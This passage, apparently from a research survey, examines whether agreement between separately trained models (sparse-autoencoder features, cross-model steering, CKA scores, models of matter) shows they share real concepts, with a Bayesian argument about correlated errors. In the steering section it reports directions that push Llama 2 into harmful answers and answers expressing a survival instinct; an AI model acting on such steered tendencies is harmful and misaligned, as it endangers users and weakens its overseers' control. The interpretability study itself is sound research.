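A few known links between models can replace some of the missing information. Ramidi and Scharp describe an experiment in which Aho and colleagues gave a program some correct links between words and images, then had it match two new words with two new images. It was right about 80 per cent of the time with 21 known links and about 90 per cent with 83, compared with 50 per cent by chance. However, these links are ground truth about other concepts, and they have to be correct.

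### Looking for preferred axes

If models had natural axes, the rotation would not matter. The *universality hypothesis* in interpretability is that separately trained networks learn the same features. The strong form of the hypothesis is that a model's activity breaks down into a definite list of features, which other models largely share. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, recounts an early test that matched single units of two networks by how their activity correlated. Some units had one clear partner, but others matched only as groups that spanned the same subspace.

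The main tool for finding such a list is now the *sparse autoencoder*. It approximates a representation h as

h ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

where b is a fixed vector, each dₖ is a learned direction, and zₖ is zero or a positive number that measures how active feature k is. The list can be much longer than the representation itself. Training makes the approximation as accurate as possible while keeping most of the z values at zero for any given input.

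This sparsity requirement can favour one set of axes over its rotations, but which set it favours depends on the combinations of qualities that are common in the data, so it may not match the concepts people have in mind. Each of the four statements in the table needs two active features on A's axes, such as "honest" and "rude", but only one on B's, such as "blunt". A sparse autoencoder trained on these four statements would favour B's axes. If most statements stood out for only one quality, as at (1, 0) or (0, 1), A's axes would give the sparser description.

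Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested whether the list is at least reproducible. They trained sparse autoencoders with 131,000 features each on the same layer of one language model, Llama 3 8B, using the same data and changing only the random seed, which sets the starting values. An algorithm paired the features of two autoencoders one to one so that the paired directions were as similar as possible on average, once for the directions that the features add to the reconstruction and once for the directions that activate them. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 30 per cent of the features were shared.

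For a much smaller model, Pythia 160M, and autoencoders with about 33,000 features, the share was 42 per cent. Adding more runs increased the number of matched features only slowly. After nine runs on Pythia, about 35 per cent of the features in any one run still had no counterpart in the other eight. Some of these unmatched features had clear meanings, such as one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, so a second run will not always find a feature that makes sense to people.

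A cosine of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees. By that standard, the direction for "honest" and the direction halfway between "honest" and "polite" would count as a match. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions almost never come that close, so a match is strong evidence that the two features are related, but it doesn't show that they stand for the same concept.

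The share of matching features also depends heavily on the method. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, counted only pairs of features that were each other's closest match and found 1.1 to 3.9 per cent. Their autoencoders were trained on 1.5 million tokens, compared with 8 billion for the Pythia ones. This probably explains much of the difference, since Paulo and Belrose found that overlap increases with training. They also found that overlap falls as the number of features grows, and that an older type of autoencoder is more stable.

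A shared seed can make features look more universal than they are. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every autoencoder in its public collection for the Gemma 2 models started from the same seed. Another group had used that collection to match features between layers, and Paulo and Belrose think the matching probably depended on the shared seed.

Very short lists of features are much more reproducible. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) looked for broad kinds of reasoning step, such as checking an intermediate result. They trained autoencoders with only 15 features on the average representation of each sentence in a model that reasons step by step. Across five seeds, 93.3 per cent of the features matched under a similar rule and the same threshold. For the same model, 14 of 15 categories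 also matched a human-written label. A list this short can cover only the largest differences between sentences, so its stability is weak evidence about finer concepts.

### The same subspace with different axes

An unmatched feature could mean that the second autoencoder missed something, or that it described the same part of the space with different axes. To find out which, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders with 16,384 features each on one layer of GPT-2. They compared only the directions that features add, and counted two features as a match if the cosine between their directions was at least 0.7. About 52 per cent of features were stable, reappearing in at least 95 per cent of the other runs. About 10 per cent were unstable, reappearing in at most 5 per cent.

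Removing thousands of the unstable features barely affected the reconstruction or GPT-2's predictions, while removing far fewer stable ones did more damage. Automatic descriptions of unstable features mentioned fragments of words more than three times as often as those of stable features.

The unstable features did not recur across runs, but the subspace they spanned did. Gerasimov and colleagues found the main directions of variation among the unstable features in one run, and these directions accounted for the unstable features in other runs almost as well as for those in the first. To see how this could happen, they built artificial 32-dimensional data with 100 known features, of which 80 pointed in general directions and 20 lay in a single plane. Each data point was the sum of eight features. Autoencoders with different seeds recovered the 80 general features almost every time, but a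 feature from the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of runs. The runs recovered the same plane but different axes within it, as in the example of honesty and politeness.

In GPT-2, the shared subspace is much larger than a plane. By a measure of effective dimension, the unstable features occupied about 60 per cent of the available dimensions, compared with 80 per cent for the stable ones. Agreement on such a large subspace rules out few candidates. Gerasimov and colleagues also acknowledge that their artificial data show how instability can arise, but not that it always arises this way in real models.

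Checking whether features recur across seeds can still help filter out those that only look meaningful. When they trained autoencoders on a version of GPT-2 with random weights, most of the stable features disappeared, although automatic descriptions could still score well. But stability doesn't show that a feature's name is right, because an autoencoder trained on the four statements in the table could find "flattering" every time and never "honest".

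### Removing a feature and its match

Two features can point in the same direction and still respond to different inputs. Li devised a stricter test, which asks whether matched features have the same effect on the model. It used two vision models, DINOv2 and SigLIP, with five autoencoders for each combination of model, layer and number of features. The test removes a feature from the model's activity and records how the output changes, then does the same for the feature's match from another seed. If the two changes are δ and δ′, the error is

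ε = Σ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ‖δ‖²

summed over a set of images. A pair passes if ε is at most 0.25. A match whose removal has the same effect at half the strength would just pass.

| Model and layer | Features | Pairs that pass | Close pairs that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 12% | 59% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 41% | 79% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 70% | 89% |

A pair of features is close if the cosine is above 0.7 both between the directions they add and between the directions that activate them. Only close pairs passed. No pairs passed when Li shuffled the matches or when one of the two autoencoders had random directions, so the passes were not due to chance. However, between 11 and 41 per cent of the close pairs had different effects.

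If a missing feature were only a different choice of axes, a combination of the other autoencoder's features should reproduce its effect. Li tested this by fitting a weighted sum of all those features. The number of passing pairs rose only slightly, from 304 to 345 out of 2,560 in DINOv2's layer 6, and hardly any feature without a close match passed. Two autoencoders can span the same subspace and still differ in when their features activate, which a weighted sum can't always correct. The results don't contradict each other, because Li studied vision models and Gerasimov and colleagues mainly studied language models, but Li's result suggests that a shared subspace may have limited practical use.

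Li had also planned to test whether features keep the same names across seeds, but the available labels for objects in the images covered too few features to determine this.

Each of these tests compares autoencoders trained on the same model. Comparing features from different models is harder, because cosine similarity between them is meaningful only after mapping one model's space into the other's. One alternative is to train a single autoencoder on several models at once, but Li notes that this aligns their concepts by construction, so the alignment is not independent evidence that the models share those concepts.

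### Carrying a direction from one model to another

The best evidence that agreement can pick out individual concepts comes from *steering*, which means changing what a model writes by adding a direction to its activity as it writes. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts*, took directions for eleven concepts from one language model and used them to steer another. The concepts included happiness, fear, harmfulness and refusal. The main models were Llama 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2, with seven or eight billion parameters each.

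The procedure has three steps:

1. Give the source model pairs of contrasting texts, such as "Pretend you're happy" and "Pretend you're sad", and extract a direction v from the differences between their representations.
2. Give both models the same texts, and find the matrix T that best converts the source's representations into the target's.
3. Add a multiple of vT to the target's activity as it writes.

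Steering a model with another model's direction often worked as well as using its own. Without steering, Llama 2 never gave harmful answers to the test questions. It gave them 96 per cent of the time when steered with its own harmfulness direction, and equally often when steered with the direction from Qwen2.

Some of this success follows from algebra. For seven of the concepts, v is the average difference between the contrasting texts, and the researchers fitted T on those same texts. If T converts each text's representation correctly, it must also convert the average difference correctly, so vT is the target's own direction. When there are fewer texts than entries in the source's representation, T can usually convert every text exactly, even between two models that have nothing in common. The results fit this explanation. In a test of corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), Llama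 2's own direction raised the probability of the relevant answer from 63.8 to 91.2 per cent, and both transferred directions raised it to 91.4 per cent.

Huang and colleagues also ran a better test, in which they fit T on texts about one concept and used it to transfer a different one. The table shows another language model's ratings of Llama 2's answers, on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Concept | No steering | Llama 2's own direction | From Qwen2, T fitted on the same concept | From Qwen2, T fitted on another concept |
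|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 5.56 | 8.52 | 9.16 | 6.34 |
| Fear | 5.74 | 7.26 | 8.84 | 5.62 |

Happiness transferred weakly and fear didn't transfer at all, but other concepts transferred better. The probability that Llama 2 gave answers expressing a survival instinct rose from 34 per cent to 61 and 64 per cent with directions from the other two models, while random matrices raised it only to 43 and 51 per cent. Harmful answers rose from zero to 94 per cent with Qwen2's direction, but only to 36 per cent with Llama 3.1's. Across all concepts, models and measures, steering moved the result the wrong way in about a fifth of comparisons, against about a tenth when T came from the same concept's texts.

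These results are evidence for the second premise. A matrix fitted on one subject can map a direction for another subject between models, as linear identifiability would imply for models that make the same predictions. But to fit T, someone has to give both models the same texts. The label comes from the source model, where a person decided which texts were examples of the concept.

Transfer doesn't check that decision. Suppose a researcher's honest texts also happen to be polite, with an average position of (1, 0.8) in model A, and the dishonest ones average (−1, −0.8). The extracted direction is (2, 1.6), which is closer to an even blend of honesty and politeness than to honesty alone. An accurate T carries this blend into model B unchanged. Steering then makes B's statements more honest and more polite, so the transfer appears to have succeeded.

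Rating the steered answers provides some check on the label for a concept that readers can recognise in the text, such as happiness. But a researcher could run the same check on the source model alone, so transferring the direction adds little to the check. Rating the answers doesn't help when readers can't recognise the concept. In the vault example, the direction that tracks convincing footage would transfer just as well as the one that tracks the diamond, and people watching the predicted footage could not tell which direction they had.

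## Whether the world, the data or the learning method explains the agreement

The third premise of the argument from agreement is that models agree because they have found the same structure in the world. But people made nearly all the training data, so the models could be agreeing on what people recorded. The agreement could also come from the learning method, since most models have similar designs and learn by similar procedures. In either case, models could agree on a variable that doesn't track the world, and comparing more models of the same kind wouldn't expose the mistake.

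### Three pressures on growing models

Huh and colleagues expect three pressures to make models more alike as they grow: more tasks, more capacity and a preference for simplicity. A model that only has to tell cats from dogs could rely on ear shape, but would need more than that if it also had to predict how the animal will move. Every added task rules out some representations, which leaves fewer ways for two models to differ. Ordinary training already imposes many tasks, because predicting the next word of web text requires grammar, geography and some arithmetic.

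A small network may be unable to express the best representation for its training objective, so two small networks can end up with different approximations of it. Larger networks are more likely to reach the best representation, even if their designs differ. But a large network can also fit the same data in many needlessly complicated ways, which could make models' representations differ. Networks tend to find simple fits even without an explicit penalty for complexity, and Huh and colleagues hypothesize that this tendency strengthens with size and prevents such differences.

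Capacity and a bias towards simplicity are properties of the learner. If all the training data came from a video game with its own physics, these properties would push models towards agreement about the game. Only the pressure from training tasks ties a model's representation to the world, and only when the world determines whether the model has done the task well. In practice, the standard is usually a human record, such as the next word someone wrote.

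Huh and colleagues add that the laws of nature may be simple, in which case a preference for simple fits would favour true ones. That is plausible for physics, but it gives little reason to expect that the simplest fit to human conversation contains the concept "honest". They also acknowledge causes of convergence unrelated to reality. Researchers often try to build systems that reason like people, and designs that suit the available computer chips are more likely to succeed.

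### Summaries that matter at a distance

The natural abstraction hypothesis makes a more direct claim about the world. Under this hypothesis, most physical systems have short summaries that are enough to predict their effects on distant things, and these summaries are the concepts people use. For example, a gear contains a huge number of moving atoms, but predicting the rest of the gearbox takes only the gear's angle of rotation, because noise wipes out the other details before they can affect distant parts. In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth (2021) divides the hypothesis into three claims and proposes an experiment for each.

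| Claim | What it says | Proposed experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Abstractability | In most physical systems, a short summary contains everything that matters far away | Simulate a realistic system in detail and measure how much information reaches distant parts |
| Convergence | A wide variety of minds learn roughly the same summaries | Train a predictor in a simulated world with known abstractions and look for them inside it |
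| Human compatibility | The summaries are the concepts that people use | Simulate a realistic system and check whether people recognise the summaries |

Agreement between models is direct evidence only for convergence. The third premise also depends on something like abstractability, and the fourth depends on human compatibility. Natural latents are a later attempt to define exactly what makes a summary natural.

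Even in physics, a summary can depend on the observer's choices. The total energy of an isolated gas is the same whoever describes it, but its entropy can depend on which large-scale quantities physicists track, and they usually track those their instruments can measure. To define entropy by counting the gas's possible states, they also have to divide a continuous range of positions and velocities into cells. The motion of the molecules doesn't determine where the divisions go, although changing the size of uniform cells only adds a constant to the entropy.

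### Models of matter

Experiments with photographs and text can't easily separate the effect of the world from the effect of human records of it. Human writing plays a smaller part in models of molecules and materials. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared 59 models. Some take the positions of atoms in space as input, others take proteins as sequences of amino acids or molecules as strings of characters, and a few are ordinary language models.

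Models that take atomic positions agreed more closely with models that take strings than vision models had with language models in earlier work. Both comparisons used a version of CKA restricted to near neighbours. Agreement between protein sequence models and protein structure models was almost twice as strong as the best of these results for small molecules. Models that predicted the energy of materials more accurately had representations more like that of UMA Medium, the most accurate model.

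The close match between strings and positions has a natural explanation in the world. The strings encode which atoms are bonded to which, and these bonds largely determine the lowest-energy shapes of the small molecules in this test. The molecules were close to those shapes, so the strings and positions contained nearly the same information, as Huh and colleagues' formal argument requires.

The trend towards UMA Medium is harder to interpret because the energy test used materials from OMat24, a dataset that was also part of UMA Medium's training data. Other models trained on OMat24 would probably do well on the test and resemble UMA Medium even if accuracy had no effect on their representations. But shared training data can't fully explain the trend, because it also appeared among models of the same family trained on the same data.

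These datasets also reflect researchers' choices of method. Of the 59 models, 34 learned from energies and forces that researchers had calculated with density functional theory, an approximate method for working out how electrons behave. For 30 of those, the calculations used versions of the same approximation, called PBE. If PBE is wrong about some class of materials, training pushes all 30 models toward the same errors. This can't explain the agreement between protein models, which didn't learn from such calculations.

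Edamadaka and colleagues also found that, on familiar kinds of material, training data affected agreement more than architecture did. eSEN models trained on OMat24 agreed more with EqV2 models, which have a different architecture but were trained on the same dataset, than with eSEN models trained on another dataset. Weak models agreed little with one another.

On larger molecules unlike those in most of the models' training data, almost all the models performed poorly, yet they represented nearly the same information and grouped by architecture instead of training data. Agreement on immediate neighbours was lower than for familiar materials, but agreement on overall structure was higher. Edamadaka and colleagues conclude that the models had collapsed onto a shared representation that lacked important chemical information. Agreement may therefore be a poor check on unfamiliar cases, where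 researchers most need a substitute for ground truth.

### What people record

Cameras mostly record the wavelengths that human eyes can see. People point them at things about the size of a person and describe the pictures in words that suit human purposes. A vision model and a language model can therefore agree on "chair" because both the photographers and the writers cared about chairs. Adding satellite images and medical scans would broaden the data, but people would still have chosen what to measure and at what resolution.

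Human senses don't fully determine which concepts people form. *Abstractions are not Natural* argues that shared concepts come from similarities between the systems that share them, but a reply to the essay points out that people developed concepts for infrared light and radio waves as their abilities grew, even though they can't see either. If the same holds for AI models, more capable ones would depend less on the limits of any one sensor, though they may still depend on the choices of the people who collected the data.

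Huh and colleagues' formal argument doesn't distinguish between the world and a human record of it, because although it concerns events that produce observations, its mathematics uses only how often observations occur together. They say so in a footnote, where they allow an "event" to be just a label for matching observations, with no physical meaning. On this reading, the pattern of co-occurrence is itself the "Platonic reality".

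Suppose people encounter sharks a million times and are attacked in ten of those encounters. Newspapers report all ten attacks and ten of the peaceful encounters. One model learns from the photographs in those reports and another from the text. In both sets of training data, half of the encounters are attacks, compared with one in 100,000 in the sea. If the other conditions of the formal argument hold, the two models learn the same association between sharks and attacks, and their perfect agreement reflects what newspapers choose to print.

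Huh and colleagues accept a version of this point. They expect larger models to reflect the biases in their data more accurately, with less exaggeration. A model that has converged in this sense would portray sharks just as the newspapers do.

### Separate samples with a common source

Two models' training sets can contain different errors, and more data should then help the models agree on what the sets have in common. Umar and Laio (2026), in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, worked this out for a simple case. Two networks with only linear layers learn from separate sets of examples. The same rule, called the teacher, generates both sets, and each set has its own random noise. Let S be the ratio of signal to noise and α the number of training examples divided by the number of entries in each input. When α is above 1, the correlation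 between what the two networks learn is

ρ = S / (S + 1/(α − 1))

If signal and noise are equally strong (S = 1), the correlation is 0.5 with twice as many examples as input entries (α = 2) and about 0.91 with 11 times as many. It falls to zero as α approaches 1, where each network has just enough freedom to fit its own noise exactly. Below α = 1 a different formula applies, and the correlation partly recovers, to 0.17 at α = 0.5. Umar and Laio found the same dip when they trained nonlinear networks on real data. They also found that closer agreement did not always go with better performance on new examples.

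The formula partly supports the idea that agreement reveals what is real. Each network has its own noise, which averages out with enough data, leaving only the teacher. But the teacher is whatever the two datasets have in common. If the people who labelled both sets share a misconception, it is part of the teacher and counts as signal. Collecting more labels from the same people would then make the networks agree on it more closely.

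Results for individual words also suggest that agreement depends on the amount of data. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* found that language models agree with text-embedding models more closely on common words than on rare ones. The pattern was consistent with noise that shrinks with the square root of a word's frequency, as the error in an average does with the number of samples. Models may therefore agree poorly on a real distinction that people seldom write about.

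In the same study, agreement rose when the researchers subtracted each model's average representation and scaled all the vectors to the same length. Some quirks of design and training therefore hide agreement instead of creating it. But subtracting averages can't remove a bias that changes how a model treats particular items, and if both models share that bias, it will still look like signal.

### What untrained networks agree on

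Networks with random weights have learned nothing about the world, so any agreement between them must come from their design and their inputs. *Convergence Without Understanding* compared 14 language models from eight families on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. The average CKA between models was 0.864 with random weights and 0.612 after training. Neighbour overlap was also lower after training, at 0.435 compared with 0.592. The study concludes that training makes initially similar models diverge, and that their remaining agreement reflects shared architecture and shared patterns in the data.

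Untrained networks can score high because a network with random weights still passes information about its input from layer to layer. Two problems that share most of their words will usually produce similar activity in it, and a long mathematical problem will produce different activity from a short question. Random transformations often preserve such similarities, so two untrained networks can agree because of surface features of the text. Here the problems came from four collections with different formats, which could have made such agreement easier.

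This agreement would still show up in a permutation test, because the networks do represent the same items as similar. A high CKA between trained language models is therefore weak evidence that they have learned anything in common, even when it is far higher than the CKA for shuffled items.

However, the drop from 0.864 to 0.612 doesn't show that the remaining agreement is left over from the untrained state. Two people who can't read might both sort a library's books by size and agree almost perfectly. After learning to read, they might sort by subject and agree less often, but their agreement would now reflect what the books are about. Training could likewise replace agreement about surface features with agreement about meaning, even as the overall score fell. The difference between the two scores can't show whether this happened. A better test would take each trained model's table of similarities,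 remove whatever the untrained tables predict, and compare what is left.

Some of the agreement is learned, since most of the stable features that Gerasimov and colleagues found in GPT-2 disappeared when its weights were random. The untrained baseline is of little use for judging agreement between vision and language models, because a photograph and its caption share no surface features that a random network could pass on.

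*Convergence Without Understanding* also sorted the problems by difficulty. CKA was 0.897 on problems that at most four of the 14 models solved, and 0.830 on problems that at least ten solved. Adding two models with about 70 billion parameters each didn't change the pattern. If models agreed because they had learned the same facts about the world, we might expect agreement to be highest on the problems they solve.

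The pattern was clear in science and in questions about popular misconceptions, negligible in common-sense problems, and reversed in mathematics, where CKA was 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. The study suggests that few correct methods exist for a mathematical problem, so models that succeed have to work in similar ways. When models fail at other problems, their attention tends to spread more evenly over the text, which could make their representations similar because none has picked out anything specific. The evidence for this mechanism is only correlational, but the result resembles the one for unfamiliar molecules, where models also agreed while performing badly.

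### Easy features dominate the score

Similarity scores weight some features more than others, and those weights don't match how much a model uses each feature. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, describe a small network trained to report two unrelated properties of its input. The easy property could be determined from a weighted sum of the input's entries, while the hard one depended on the entries in combination. The network learned both perfectly and used them in the same way, to give a yes-or-no answer. Yet in the layer just before the answers, the easy property accounted for more than 50 per cent of the variance and the hard one for only about 5 per cent.

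Part of the gap arises because networks learn easy properties first. The gap narrowed when the researchers trained a network on the hard property before the easy one. The bias also appeared in transformers and image-recognition networks, and generally persisted under different training settings. Properties that are common in the data also take up more of the variance.

A tenfold difference in variance has a much larger effect on CKA, which compares squared quantities. Suppose two models represent only these two properties, and the easy one has ten times the variance of the hard one. If the models represent the easy property identically but their representations of the hard property are unrelated, CKA is 100/101, or about 0.99. If they agree only on the hard property, CKA is 1/101, or about 0.01, even though they still agree on one property out of two.

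Comparisons between trained networks show the same distortion. A network that computed both properties looked very similar to one that computed only the easy property and very different from one that computed only the hard property. Networks trained on several hard tasks looked less like one another than like networks trained on easier tasks with the same inputs. Lampinen and colleagues suggest this bias might help explain why very different AI models score about equally well when researchers compare them with brains. The scores could mostly reflect simple or common features that any training objective would produce.

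Models also represent hard properties differently because there is more than one way to compute them. Suppose a speaker says yes or no and privately believes yes or no. The statement is honest when the two match, so determining honesty requires both the words and the belief. One network might compute it with a unit for each kind of lie, and another with a unit for each kind of honest statement.

| Says | Believes | Network with units for lies | Network with units for honest statements |
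|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | (0, 0) | (1, 0) |
| No | No | (0, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Yes | No | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |
| No | Yes | (0, 1) | (0, 0) |

A linear probe can separate honest statements from lies perfectly in either network. But the first network does not distinguish the two kinds of honest statement, and the second does not distinguish the two kinds of lie, so no map can fully convert either representation into the other. If the four cases are equally common, the CKA between the networks is only 0.2.

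Easy features can thus produce high agreement between models that differ on a hard concept, and models can appear to disagree even when both compute the hard concept. Easy features influence the score more because of how networks learn and how the measure combines variance, not because they are more real than hard ones.

### How training chooses among equal solutions

Many different representations can produce the same outputs, so something must favour matching representations for separately trained models to agree. Two theoretical studies find that the training procedure does this.

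Ziyin and Chuang (2025), in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, study a block of layers that each multiply their input by a matrix. For example, suppose a two-layer network receives two numbers and has to output four times each. The first layer multiplies them by p and q, and the second by 4/p and 4/q. Any nonzero p and q give the right outputs. But distances between hidden representations depend almost entirely on the second number if p = 1 and q = 8, and almost entirely on the first if p = 8 and q = 1.

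The usual training method, *stochastic gradient descent*, estimates the best change to the weights from a few examples at a time. Random errors in the training labels make these estimates fluctuate even after the network has found an optimal solution. The effect is roughly as if training minimised

average error + η × average squared gradient

where η sets the size of each step and the gradient measures how sharply the error changes with the weights. If both inputs vary equally and both labels are equally noisy, the extra term in the example is proportional to the sum of the squared weights:

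p² + q² + 16/p² + 16/q²

This sum is 81.25 when p = 1 and q = 8, and reaches its minimum of 16 when p = q = 2. Two networks trained this way therefore both give the two numbers equal weight, although the task does not require it.

Ziyin and Chuang prove a more general version, in which two such networks can have different widths and depths and learn from different transformations of the same data, provided the transformations lose no information. Every layer of one network will match every layer of the other, up to rotation and scale. Almost all the optimal solutions lack this property, so in this model the training procedure accounts entirely for the match.

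The proof requires the network's remaining errors to be independent of its input, a condition that real language models don't meet. Shi and colleagues found that the training procedure also determines whether distances agree from run to run in a linear network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. Experiments with networks that met the theory's assumptions confirmed its main predictions, but several predictions failed for more realistic networks. The theorems show that training can produce agreement that the task doesn't require, but not how much of the agreement between large models arises this way.

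In both theorems, the data still help explain the agreement. Ziyin and Chuang's two networks learn the same relationship from versions of the same inputs, and the paper cites earlier work that found no agreement between models trained on completely unrelated data. The networks get their shared information from the data, but the training procedure determines how they arrange it. This matters for concept mapping because nearest neighbours and CKA depend on the arrangement. A training procedure that always favours equal weights would make two models agree on distances that neither the world nor the task determines.

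### Natural or merely convergent

*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong in May 2026, combines all three explanations. It compares concepts to the bodies of sharks and dolphins, which evolved separately but look alike, partly because both animals need to move quickly through water and partly because both have a backbone. Squid hunt in the same water without a backbone and have a very different shape.

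By analogy, minds should form similar concepts when they face similar pressures in similar environments. The most general pressure is that storing and processing information takes resources, so any mind benefits from compact descriptions. The concept "apple" is useful because a few variables, such as position and speed, replace roughly 10²⁵ atomic quantities. Less general pressures come from the scale at which a system operates, its senses and whether it learns from human language.

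The essay accepts that models converge but denies that this shows their concepts are features of the world. On this view, visitors from another planet would probably share our arithmetic and our idea of a solid object, but would be likely to have concepts for chairs, money and promises only if they studied people. The essay's main evidence that concepts can depend on a network's design comes from altered images that fool image classifiers.

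One reader replies that the important pressures are nearly universal, because any capable system needs to predict well and to use time and memory efficiently. If systems had to share much more than this before their concepts matched, the natural abstraction hypothesis would no longer be interesting. The reader also doubts that "good", as people understand it, is a natural abstraction.

Pressures that all systems share, such as the need to keep their programs short, may not be enough to give them the same concepts, because these pressures don't determine what each system needs to predict. *Abstractions are not Natural* illustrates this with an imaginary game on a grid of 36 squares that a player can turn black or white. One system scores points for black squares in the top half and white squares in the bottom half. Another scores points for white squares around the edge and black squares in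 the middle. The two systems are otherwise identical, and both have to keep their programs short, but the first would probably form the concept "top half" and the second the concept "outer edge".

One defence of natural abstractions is that narrow systems like these may each use only some of the available natural concepts, while systems with broad abilities would need nearly all of them. On this view, if capable, general systems with different goals and constraints failed to converge, that would be strong evidence against the hypothesis. This is a clear test, but a defender can always say that systems which disagree weren't general enough. The convergent account has a weakness too, since its supporters can respond to any disagreement by looking for a pressure that the systems didn't share.

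Differences between people's concepts may already be a problem for the idea of natural abstractions. A reader commenting on *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* points out that languages, cultures and academic fields develop different concepts, although human brains have almost the same design. A defender of the hypothesis could reply that each group selects different concepts from one natural set, and the comment doesn't rule this out.

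### Observations that would separate the explanations

Researchers could test the three explanations by changing the world, the data or the learning method while holding the other two fixed. The table shows what each explanation predicts if it alone accounts for the agreement.

| Models to compare | World | Data | Learning method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same world, but records made by different people or instruments | They agree | They disagree | They agree |
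| Same records, but different learning methods | They agree | They agree | They disagree |
| Unrelated worlds, but records and models made in the same way | They disagree | They agree on habits of recording | They agree |

Models trained on unrelated data don't agree, which is evidence that the learning method isn't the whole explanation. Among models of matter, sharing a dataset mattered more for agreement than sharing a design when the materials were familiar. This is expected whether the world or the data explains the agreement. Design mattered more when the molecules were unfamiliar.

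There is much less evidence from models trained on different records of the same world, which researchers most need to separate the world's influence from that of the data. Photographs and captions are produced differently, but people with similar interests made both. Databases of protein sequences and structures are closer to independent records because they come from different laboratory methods, and models of the two agree strongly. However, some of these models learned from both kinds of data, and scientists chose which proteins to study.

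Researchers could help separate natural abstractions from merely convergent ones by training a series of capable models whose goals shift in small steps from one task to another. The defence of natural abstractions predicts a discrete set of concepts with no intermediates, so each model should use concepts from the same fixed set, and a concept should appear or disappear as a whole. If concepts instead depend on the particular pressures each model faces, they could drift a little with each step.

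The explanation may well differ between concepts. Physics constrains any system that has to predict how solid objects move, whoever recorded the data. Promises and honesty exist only among people, so models must learn about them largely from what people do and write. That isn't a flaw in itself when the aim is to find a human concept, but models can also learn people's mistakes. In the vault example, if a theft is too skilful for anyone to notice, every written report will describe the diamond as safe. Models trained on separate collections of these reports would agree about what people believed but could all be wrong about where the diamond was.

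## How much agreement proves when models are not independent

Agreement between models can be evidence that a concept mapping is right even if the models share some mistakes. The more likely the models would be to agree even if the mapping were wrong, the weaker the evidence. Probability theory shows how to calculate the strength of the evidence, and studies of the mistakes language models share suggest how much this matters.

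### Five witnesses

Say that a model *backs* a concept mapping if, on some chosen test, it contains a variable that matches the proposed one. Bayes' rule gives the odds that the mapping is right after every model has backed it:

odds after = odds before × P(all back it | right) / P(all back it | wrong)

Suppose each of five models accepts a right mapping with probability 0.9 and a wrong one with probability 0.1. If the models are independent, each acceptance multiplies the odds that the mapping is right by 9. Five acceptances multiply the odds by 9⁵ = 59,049, which turns a 50% chance that the mapping is right into near certainty.

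Now suppose that when the mapping is wrong, there is a 0.2 chance that a shared bias leads all five models to back it anyway. The probability that all five back a wrong mapping is then

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1⁵ = 0.200008

The probability that all five models back a correct mapping is still 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, so the factor by which their agreement multiplies the odds falls from 59,049 to about 3. Their agreement then raises a probability of 50 per cent to only about 75 per cent.

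Adding models can't raise the factor above 5, however reliably they endorse correct mappings, because the numerator is at most 1 and the denominator is at least 0.2. With the figures above, the factor stays below 5.

| Models, all backing the mapping | Factor if independent | Factor with the shared bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 81 | 3.9 |
| 5 | 59,049 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 3.5 billion | 1.7 |

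The factor falls after the second model because even a correct mapping should occasionally fail to match in a model. By the sixteenth model, unanimous agreement is slight evidence against the mapping. The factor would fall more slowly if models tended to miss the same correct mappings, but the limit of 5 would still hold.

The chance of a shared bias therefore matters much more than the number of models. If that chance were 0.01 instead of 0.2, agreement among five models would multiply the odds by 59, which would raise a probability of 50 per cent to about 98 per cent. Nobody has measured this chance for concept mappings.

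### When witnesses tell the same story

Philosophers have studied the same problem with human witnesses. C. I. Lewis argued in 1946 that even rather unreliable witnesses make a story probable if they tell it independently, because they could have told so many false stories that they would be unlikely to agree on one by chance. Laurence BonJour later argued that the witnesses need no individual credibility, provided they are independent and their reports agree.

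The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* sets out a proof by Erik Olsson that BonJour was wrong, on the standard definition of independence. Let E₁ and E₂ be two reports that A is true. They are *conditionally independent* if, for anyone who already knows whether A is true, one report gives no further information about the other:

P(E₂ | E₁, A) = P(E₂ | A) and P(E₂ | E₁, not A) = P(E₂ | not A)

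If neither report changes the probability of A by itself, the two together don't change it either, because each multiplies the odds of A by 1. Michael Huemer, who gave an early version of the argument, later avoided the conclusion by defining independence differently, but the definition above is the usual one.

Agreement among the predictors in the vault example can be worthless as evidence. They all represent *c* (whether the footage looks convincing), so they will all agree that the direction for *c* stands for "the diamond is in the vault", whether or not it does. Each model's agreement multiplies the odds that this claim is true by about 1, and so does the combined agreement of a thousand models.

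Bovens and Hartmann (2003) and Olsson (2005) proved that no measure of how well a set of reports fits together guarantees that a better fit makes the reports more likely to be true. Similarly, turning a score such as CKA into a probability that a mapping is right requires assumptions about how the models could have gone wrong.

### Independent lies

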